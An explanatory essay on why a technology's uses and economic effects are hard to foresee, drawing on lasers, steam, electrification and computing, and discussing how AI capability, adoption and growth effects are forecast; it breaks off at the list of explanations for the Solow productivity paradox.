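# How the capabilities and uses of a new technology become known, and how AI capability is forecast

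## What has to become known about a new technology

People learn what a new technology can do, what it is good for and how it affects society at different times, sometimes decades apart. In 1957 and 1958, for example, Arthur Schawlow of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and Charles Townes, a consultant there, worked out how to build a laser. Bell's patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent. *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, by the economist Rosenberg, quotes Townes's account of their reason, which was that light waves had never been important for communications, so the invention had little to do with Bell's business. Bell did apply in July 1958, and the patent site PatentYogi lists the title as "Masers and maser communications system" (a maser does with microwaves what a laser does with light). But the first fibre-optic telephone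 cable across the Atlantic, which carries calls as laser light, dates from 1988. According to Rosenberg, it could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966.

There were four separate things to find out about the laser, as there are about any new technology:

- whether it works, that is, whether anyone can get the device to do the basic thing its designers intended;
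- what it can do: its capabilities, meaning whatever it does under some set of conditions, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so;
- what it is good for: its uses, meaning the purposes for which people employ a capability;
- what that use does to people and economies: its effects, harms as well as benefits.

In May 1960, Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories showed that a laser could work by producing pulses of red light from a ruby, as the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea* recounts. The full range of what lasers could do was not yet known. By December, a group at Bell had produced a continuous infrared beam from a gas.

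These things do not always become known in the order listed. In November 1957, two and a half years before anyone had built a laser, Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote down communication and radar among its possible uses. He had therefore written down the right answer before Bell's lawyers got it wrong. But it was one of several guesses, and *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) quotes Gould's view that the most exciting prospect was to concentrate energy in a small volume, perhaps enough for nuclear fusion. Such a list gives a company little to act on, even if one of the guesses is right.

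Adoption is the spread of a use among people and organisations. A complementary innovation is a further invention, or a reorganisation of work, without which the first invention yields little. The laser, for example, needed glass fibre to be useful in telephony, so Bell's lawyers would have had to foresee the fibre too.

### General-purpose technologies

Uses and effects are especially hard to survey when a technology can find a place in almost any trade. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, named a class of such technologies and gave it three marks:

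- Pervasiveness: many sectors of the economy use the technology as an input.
- Scope for improvement: the technology keeps getting cheaper or better for a long time.
- Innovational complementarity: an advance in the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it, and their inventions in turn make it more worthwhile to improve the technology.

Semiconductors show how the three work together. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent by about 1990. As circuits became cheaper, engineers used them for jobs that nobody had thought of as calculation, such as mixing fuel and air in a car engine, an example from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. Each new application enlarged the market for chips, and making more of them helped lower their price again.

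In this theory, a carmaker's decision to design around electronic circuits depends on how good circuits will be in several years, and a chip maker's investment depends on what carmakers will invent. If neither can predict the other's progress, both may hold back. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that this difficulty can slow technical advance in every sector involved.

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey instead define a general-purpose technology as a technology, or a closely related group of technologies, that is widely used across most of the economy, gains in efficiency and range over time, and enables a cascade of further inventions. Requiring wide use is a looser test than requiring many uses, so it admits the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, which each did a single kind of job for many people. Bekar and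 colleagues also require that the technology have no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen, and they observe that such technologies start out crude. They judge that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, though when it became one is debatable.

Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic effects out of their definition of a general-purpose technology. Some economists include them, but this makes it true by definition that such technologies have large effects, so nobody can test whether they always do. Lasers meet all of Bekar and colleagues' criteria, yet they fitted so well into existing industries that they caused no great upheaval in the economy as a whole. Calling AI a general-purpose technology in this sense therefore leaves open how large its effects will be. The economic historian Field doubts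 that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a class. Bekar and colleagues reply that the class marks one end of a continuum and is useful in theories of growth. That seems a fair defence of the concept, but it is a weaker reason to expect AI to follow the steam engine's timetable.

Many economists now consider AI a general purpose technology. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, find that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, appears to have all three characteristics of one. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, examine each characteristic separately.

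Improvement is the easiest to document. In 2007 a graphics chip, the type of processor developers now use to train most AI, cost $349 and performed 0.3 trillion arithmetic operations a second. In 2024 a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion. Over roughly the same period, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months.

Estimates of how widely AI is used depend on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of firms were using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the samples, since the Census Bureau's represents US firms in general and McKinsey's contains many large corporations. Estimates also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In a Gallup survey from the end of 2025, half of US workers had used AI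 at work, but only 13 percent used it daily.

Baily and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of complementary innovation. OpenAI's models already existed, but people had used them through code or a website for developers. In 2022, OpenAI released a chat window that made them accessible to everyone else.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early test of pervasiveness, relied on ratings of which tasks in each occupation a language model could affect. Those ratings concern capability, so they could not show what people would use the models for. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, was more cautious than most, although he had helped to invent the concept of a general-purpose technology (GPT). He argued that AI's early commercial applications were narrow, though extremely profitable, and had succeeded where firms did not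 first need to rebuild their operations around digital technology. AI would need further innovations to become a general-purpose technology across many commercial sectors. The adoption figures of 2026 make it harder to call AI's applications narrow, but they don't address his point about reorganisation. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, describes companies as still learning where to use the technology in their work.

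### AI models and the conditions under which they work

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight or parameter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, pictures or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

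Developers have to test a finished AI model to find out what it can do. They choose the data, the amount of compute and the rewards used to train it, but they do not write its abilities line by line, as a programmer would with ordinary software.

Running a trained model is called inference. A user supplies a prompt, such as a question or instruction, and the model computes a response. Extra computation during inference can also improve results. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most in fields such as mathematics and programming.

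Most people never use a model on its own. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues call much the same thing scaffolding. The same model may accomplish more in a better harness, so a claim that a model "can" or "cannot" do something is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt, the harness and the amount of computation.

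Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score shows what a model can do under test conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

Who can test a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through an interface the developer controls. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, can be open-weight or closed.

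### What a forecast states

Suppose that in March 2026 someone wants to predict what share of US firms will tell the Census Bureau two years later that they use AI. The forecasts here are invented. A point forecast is a single value, such as 30 percent. An interval forecast gives a range and a probability, such as an 80 percent chance that the share will be between 22 and 45 percent. A forecast can also give the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a 60 percent chance that the share will exceed 28 percent. One outcome can rarely prove such a probability wrong, so checking a forecaster requires a set of forecasts.

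The word "median" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A single forecaster's median is the value they consider the outcome equally likely to exceed or fall below. A group's median is the middle answer when the members' answers are sorted. It can look precise even when the members disagree widely.

A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for which source, definition and date will decide the outcome. Without one, "Most firms will use AI by the spring of 2026" would be false by the Census figure and true by the McKinsey figure. If a question is resolved by a panel's later judgement of what happened, forecasters are predicting what the panel will say, which is different from estimating the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, revised the first report from its monthly surveys, the Longitudinal Expert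 AI Panel (LEAP), because of an error over a question of this kind, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

A scenario describes a plausible outcome, and it becomes a forecast only when someone attaches a probability to it. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI in 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, that range from stagnation to faster progress.

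The surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collect forecasts of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. A question about capabilities is whether AI systems will surpass human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A question about adoption is what share of firms will tell the Census Bureau in 2028 that they use AI, and one about effects is how fast the US economy would grow in a world with more advanced AI.

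The same people can expect large advances in AI capability and only modest effects on economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy. According to its abstract, the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but annual economic growth of 2.5 percent, only half a percentage point above the typical medium-run baseline of government and private forecasters. A person can consistently hold both views if they think that adoption will be slow or that complementary innovations will take years. But anyone who derives an economic forecast directly from a capability forecast has made an assumption about use, often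 without stating it.

The best-developed quantitative methods for AI start from training compute, benchmark scores or the length of tasks that models complete, and are mainly meant to forecast capability. It is less clear what people can infer from them about uses and effects. For capabilities, uses and effects alike, the question is which ones people can foresee, how far ahead, and by what means.

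## Why the uses of an invention are hard to foresee

The story of Bell's patent lawyers is one of many that Rosenberg collected to show that an invention's uses can remain uncertain long after someone has shown that it works. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had encouraged the opposite view, that the entrepreneur who first succeeds with an innovation settles the big questions and other firms need only imitate. Rosenberg thinks the first success raises new questions, especially economic ones, and he gives several reasons why people answer them badly.

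### Rosenberg's sources of uncertainty

New inventions usually work poorly. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a huge room and was very unreliable because its 18,000 vacuum tubes all had to work at once. At about that time, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea that computers had a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson was not far wrong about the computers of the time. But Watson overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become.

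Scientists can make the same mistake about a machine whose purpose they understand. In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because it expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing engines weighed slightly over one pound per horsepower. Within a year, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's figure was nearly 40 times too high.

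An invention may also have to wait for a complementary innovation, as the laser had to wait for optical fibre. Fibre existed in the early 1960s but could not yet carry telephone calls. Its first important application was in medicine, where doctors used it to look inside the body. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry from as late as 1981 that does not discuss fibre. The wait can be short or long. When the dynamo made electricity cheaper in the 1880s, an industry that used electricity to make aluminium appeared almost at once. The electric motor took much longer to develop, and factories took decades to reorganise around it.

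People tend to picture a new technology as an addition to the system they already know. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, useful where the terrain ruled out another canal. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use it for private messages between two points that no wire could connect. In 1915, the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company described the wireless telephone in much the same way. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because they were the only occasion when one person regularly addressed a mass audience.

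Many inventors set out to solve one narrow problem. British inventors of the eighteenth century built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Later improvements made it a source of power for textile factories and iron mills. In the United States before the Civil War, its main use was transport, and later in the nineteenth century it drove electric generators.

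It is even harder to foresee what an invention will do in another industry. By the mid-1990s, airlines were using computers to choose flight paths that took advantage of high-altitude winds, which Rosenberg estimated was probably saving well over $1 billion a year in fuel. To predict this in the 1940s, a computer engineer would have had to know about airline operations and foresee weather satellites.

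Finally, somebody has to identify a need. David Sarnoff, who had little education, imagined radio bringing news and music into every household, and he pursued the idea as head of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) after the First World War. Marconi understood the equipment but had not thought of this use. In 1956 Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist and computer pioneer, still thought of computers as scientific instruments. He said it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if a machine for solving differential equations shared its basic logic with one for department-store bills. People must also be willing to pay to have the need met. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

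Competition adds to the uncertainty, because a rival technology may meet the same need better. The prospects for communication satellites worsened unexpectedly in the 1980s as optical fibre spread. Older technologies can also improve in response to competition from new ones. Some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron-hulled steamships were introduced. They included machinery that cut the crew a ship needed by two thirds.

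Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" describes this situation better than "uncertainty", because people deciding whether to invest lack even roughly informative probabilities for the possible outcomes. If he is right, asking inventors for better probabilities won't help much, and it makes more sense to ask how uses are discovered.

### How people find uses

Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, starts from the fact that different people hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. A firm has technical knowledge of what it can make, but it may lack what he calls entrepreneurial knowledge, which is knowledge of other firms and industries, including what they need and what they might invent. Market knowledge is what anyone can learn by looking at products already on sale. An engineer may know how to build a computer but not how an insurance company handles its paperwork,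 while the insurance company has no idea that a computer is possible. Even if they meet, their conversation may achieve nothing because the product is still too hypothetical.

A small model shows why this matters. Suppose that invention A would be more valuable in combination with another invention, B. Before B exists, the expected profit from developing A is

V(A) − r + s × k × V(A,B)

where V(A) is what A earns on its own, r is the cost of developing it, V(A,B) is the extra value of having both inventions, s is the share of that extra value that A's inventor would receive, and k is the probability that A's inventor assigns to finding B and making the combination work.

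In a made-up example, inventions A and B each cost 10 to develop and earn 8 on their own. Together they create a further 10, which the inventors split equally. Developing both would cost 20 and yield 26. But if A's inventor has never heard of B, k is zero and A's inventor expects to lose 2. B's inventor is in the same position, so neither goes ahead. Stronger patents would do little to help. If k were 0.1, A's inventor would expect to lose 1 even if promised the entire extra 10. If B were already on sale, however, A's inventor could examine it, which would bring k close to 1. With an equal split, A's inventor would then expect a profit of about 3.

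Someone therefore has to develop one of the inventions for another reason. Bresnahan argues that this often happens through an "inversion", in which demand for a less valuable use funds a technology before anyone sees how to exploit the more valuable one. His main example is the computer. During the Second World War, scientists and engineers needed calculations such as artillery tables, had military funding, and knew enough to build the machines themselves. IBM already sold data-processing equipment to businesses, but it invested overwhelmingly in mechanical and electromechanical devices. It worked with Aiken on a calculating machine only because he asked, after the calculator company Monroe had turned him down. IBM became fully aware of the computer's business potential after about 1951, once electronic computers existed for everyone to see.

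People had often forecast that computers would be useful for everything. Bresnahan doesn't count these forecasts as entrepreneurial knowledge, because they were too vague to guide investment.

The personal computer followed a similar path. In June 1978, a magazine article based on Apple's own account of its Apple II suggested games, teaching, household budgets, and control of heating, lights and burglar alarms. Its screen was only 40 characters wide, which was fine for games but awkward for word processing and spreadsheets. The programs that turned personal computers into office machines came from outsiders. Michael Shrayer wrote the first word processor for them, Electric Pencil, because he needed to print manuals for other software he was selling, though the inventor of VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, had accounting work in mind. Both could already buy a personal computer, so they didn't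 have to imagine what one might be like.

Shrayer's program is an example of what the economist Eric von Hippel calls user innovation, in which people create or modify a product to meet their own needs. The first computers are another example, since scientists built them for their own calculations. Users often know things about their work that a manufacturer would find hard to learn by asking them.

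People discover some uses of a product only after long experience with it, a process economists call learning by using. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for irregular heartbeat and angina. By the time Rosenberg wrote, doctors were using the drugs for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure, gastrointestinal bleeding and alcoholism. They found most of these uses after cardiologists had begun prescribing the drugs. Aspirin had been on sale for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks. Bodies are complicated and differ from one another, so nobody could have worked out all these effects from the chemistry. Users of an AI model can likewise discover abilities its developers had not tested for.

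Even when many firms foresee a use, they may not know what to build. In 1983, *Time* reported that bankers expected customers to bank from home through an electronic package that would also offer recipes and film reviews. Banks, publishers and computer companies spent heavily on such services over the next dozen years, but none created a mass market. According to Bresnahan, banking alone offered households too little, and the wider packages required one organiser to know what many industries could supply. Publishers also wanted closed systems that prevented copying, which did not suit everyone else.

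The open internet removed the need for an organiser. In April 1995, Bill Gates of Microsoft told colleagues about a web page where people could look up the status of a FedEx package. He pointed out how much work it would have been for FedEx to negotiate with Microsoft to offer the same service on its closed network. The bankers of 1983 were right about the use, but they could not tell from that which system would deliver it.

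### How accurate past forecasts have been

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal and says he deliberately chose some of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. A collection of famous successes will contain a lot of excessive pessimism, because it leaves out the inventions that people correctly dismissed. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in a reply to Rosenberg's paper, points to errors in the other direction. He says that people in the 1950s had plenty of imagination, but they expected space travel to be common by the 1990s and did not expect decentralised information and communication to be the technology that preoccupied everyone.

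A fairer test starts with a set of predictions and checks what happened to them. Several researchers have done this:

- Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions by Americans about technologies and their effects.
- Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in a book published in 1967.
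- The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) covers Japanese government surveys that ask experts about technology up to 30 years ahead.
- Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasting methods and time horizons.
- Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020.

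| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Made 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | Made in 1967 for 2000 | Panel rated the prediction good and fulfilled | About 45% |
| Institute for Future Engineering | Five surveys, 1970–1991 | Realised at least in part | About 70% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more years ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
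| Kott and Perconti | Made in the 1990s for 2020 | Working system exists, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules. As Kott and Perconti explain, Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event predicted for 20 years ahead had to occur within six years of the stated date. Even forecasts of ten years or less passed this test only 38 to 39 percent of the time. The scoring behind the Japanese figure was much more lenient. Assessors later judged 10 percent of the topics in the 1991 survey fully realised and 58 percent partly realised.

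Kott and Perconti were lenient in a different way. They counted a prediction as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, the predicted system had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use. Before ten senior army scientists graded the predictions, Kott and Perconti discarded those too vague to assess and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the rest. Removing the qualifications probably made some forecasters look more confident than they were.

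These results are also hard to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, as Muehlhauser (2017) notes in a review of Kahn and Wiener's record for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a correct prediction was insightful or obvious. Muehlhauser is more critical of the pair's confidence, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, about twice the share that came true. Their worst-rated predictions included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

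A larger gap in this evidence is that Kott and Perconti, as they acknowledge, did not count false negatives, meaning technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted. Many of Rosenberg's cases are omissions of this sort. Marconi, for example, had a different market in mind for radio and did not examine the idea of home entertainment. Forecasters could be right about 76 percent of the items on their list and still leave out most of the uses that later mattered. So the high scores do not refute Rosenberg, though they count against any claim that long-range technology forecasting is hopeless.

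Some people have foreseen uses correctly. Two of Kahn and Wiener's four best-rated predictions were the pervasive use of computers in business and the use of lasers for many purposes, including measurement, communication, cutting and welding. But they were writing in 1967, when lasers were seven years old and firms had been adapting computers to business since the early 1950s. Kahn and Wiener had what Bresnahan would call market knowledge, which Bell's lawyers lacked in 1958.

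Wang's *Technological predictions* lists other correct predictions that came much earlier: video calls (predicted in 1940), diagnosis by a remote doctor (1957), and a machine that would receive a newspaper by radio at home each morning (1938). All three are new ways to do things people already valued, which may be why they were easier to think of than broadcasting or the spreadsheet. The predictions were much less useful as guides to timing. Radio experts in 1938, for example, believed that only certain technical details remained to be solved before the home newspaper was possible.

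The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports an assessment in which about 80 percent of the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. But picking out good forecasters in hindsight has the same problem as picking out successful inventions, because one of many writers was likely to do well. Kott and Perconti recommend pooling forecasts from several people for this reason.

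### Errors about performance and errors about use

Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of changes in the technology itself. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. That makes sense if, as Bresnahan argues, other people have the knowledge these experts lack. However, effects are not quite the same as uses, and Wise did not separate the two.

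The distinction matters because extending past trends is a reasonable way to predict performance and cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies using a generalised version of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a roughly exponential rate. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount specific to that technology, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain further into the future.

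Farmer and Lafond backtested this by forecasting from the earlier part of each record and comparing the forecasts with the later part. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies and time horizons followed the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate how wrong a cost projection is likely to be, which Rosenberg thinks people cannot do for predictions of an invention's uses.

Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total quantity produced so far, instead of to the date as Moore's law does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than Moore's law, and that the two usually err in the same direction.

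Trends may also explain why some fields are easier to forecast. In Albright's study, about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. He suggests that the trends of rising capability and falling cost were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern, with an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. However, they consider the reasons far from obvious. Fye and colleagues also found that computer forecasts were more accurate, but could not explain the difference from their data.

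Extrapolation would have helped with only some of Rosenberg's cases. It could have corrected Watson's view of the computer once there were a few years of progress to measure. It would have helped the committee of 1940 less, because the committee was judging a new kind of aircraft engine with little or no record of progress to extrapolate from. Consistent with this, Fye and colleagues found that expert judgement was best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

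Cost forecasts are most valuable in cases like the video recorder, where the use was known but firms disagreed about whether and when the machine would be good enough. Rosenberg notes that some developers in both the United States and Japan knew how large the home market could be. RCA and Ampex, the American pioneers, gave up before they had a truly usable product, while Matsushita and Sony went on to make thousands of small improvements. Their manufacturing experience made the Japanese firms more confident that they could reach the cost and performance that households required.

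When nobody has thought of the use, a forecaster has no such threshold to aim at. Luu graded the predictions of several futurists and scored Ray Kurzweil, who is known for relying on exponential trends, at 7 percent. Aiken's error in 1956 had nothing to do with how fast or cheap computers would become. With a good forecast of chip prices, Apple could have predicted in 1978 that its next computer could have more memory and a better screen, but not that accountants would want to buy it.

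## How long benefits take to reach the economy

People can know what a technology is good for long before it makes a country noticeably richer. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), most observers of American industry believed by 1904 that nearly every large machine tool would eventually have its own electric motor. They were right, but in 1899 electric motors had supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, and productivity in American manufacturing did not start growing rapidly until the 1920s. The delay was even longer for steam power.

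### Growth accounting and the steam engine

Economists estimate these delays with growth accounting. It splits a country's growth into a part that comes from more capital (buildings, machines and other equipment), a part that comes from more labour, and whatever is left over:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

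Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour don't explain. It includes better techniques and better organisation, as well as any errors in the statistics. Between 1831 and 1873, Britain's output grew by 2.4 percent a year. More capital contributed 0.9 percentage points and more labour 0.75, which leaves 0.75 for total factor productivity. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives these figures and uses the same method to estimate how much steam contributed to growth.

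A technology can raise output per worker in two ways: workers can get more of it, or it can become cheaper to run. To measure the effect of having more steam power, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned. From 1870 to 1910 this was 3.9 percent a year times 2.2 percent, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. To measure the effect of cheaper steam power, he calculated how much money it saved:

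1. The annual cost of one horsepower, in the prices of 1900, fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, a saving of £3.9.
2. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower near the end of that period, so the total saving was £37.67 million a year.
3. That was 1.84 percent of Britain's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year.
4. Spread over 40 years, it comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

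The costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester, so they may not apply to every user. The two effects add up to 0.14 percentage points a year. Railways, which ran on steam engines, contributed another 0.07. The table below gives Crafts's totals for steam and comparable figures for computers, software and telecommunications equipment, which he took from work by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

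| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecommunications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed most between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years, counting from James Watt's improved engine, patented in 1769.

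A technology that makes up a tiny part of an economy cannot add much to growth, however fast it improves. Between 1760 and 1800 the productivity of steam power rose by 2.8 percent a year, but Britain had so few steam engines that this added only 0.005 percentage points a year to the growth of the whole economy. In 1830 steam engines were still only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital.

Steam spread slowly because many factory owners already had cheap power from water. In Britain, steam did not provide as much power as water until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. In most parts of the United States, steam did not become cheaper than water for manufacturers until the 1850s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power, and steam was hardly used in farming or in services other than transport.

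Early engines also burned a lot of coal. Watt's engines worked at low pressure, and engineers later realised that high-pressure engines would need much less fuel. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. But these engines needed much better boilers to be reliable, and did not make economic sense in textile mills until after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. After 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure worked, engineers put far more effort into it. The same work took about 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 pounds with his engine, 5 pounds with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

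The figure of 80 years depends on the starting point, and counting from the Cornish engines gives a delay closer to 50 years. Crafts left out spillovers, which are benefits to firms that did not pay for them, such as the advantages of larger industrial towns. He thinks spillovers probably mattered more after 1850, so counting them would make steam's late contribution look even larger relative to its early one.

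### From line shafts to electric motors

Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, half the time steam took. In 1899, some 17 years after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and even in towns and cities the share was only 8 percent (David 1990).

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

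The first factories to use electric power, in the 1880s, replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. Electricity was usually cheaper than steam for a factory that needed only a little power. It could also carry power from a distant river, but large plants otherwise had little reason to switch.

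In the 1890s, some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could switch off an idle group, or put machines that did related jobs in the same workshop. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was usually only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so this saving reduced the factory's total costs only slightly.

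Under unit drive, every machine had its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines because it required so much motor capacity. A motor driving a group of machines had to handle only their average load, since they rarely all ran at full power at once. Individual motors each had to handle their machine's maximum load, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a group motor.

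Unit drive turned out to be worth the expense because it freed manufacturers to rearrange the factory. The salesmen who first promoted electric drive had promised savings on coal. With unit drive, manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work and, with the shafts gone, put overhead cranes anywhere. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. In 1901, the engineer Francis Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

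Manufacturers knew about the main benefit of electricity by 1901, but it did not supply half of American factory power until almost two decades later. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. The real price of electricity from regional utilities also did not fall substantially until after 1914–1917. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year.

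David and Wright think the surge came from electrification together with changes in the labor market and investment. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The First World War and then new laws cut off this supply of workers. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. High investment in the 1920s also gave firms a chance to build new plants designed for unit drive.

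David and Wright's comparison with Britain supports this. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. Productivity growth in British manufacturing also accelerated, but only to 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. The British economy had other problems in those years, including the loss of export markets, and David and Wright also point to weaker education and training. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast factories would adopt electricity could still have been badly wrong about how much it would raise their productivity.

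### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He had a point. US total factor productivity had grown by about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989, according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Economists offered three kinds of explanation for what became known as the Solow paradox:

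- The statistics missed much of what computers contributed.
- Enthusiasts had exaggerated what computers could do for productivity, or how much firms were really spending on them.
- The benefits would come, but only after a long and expensive transition.

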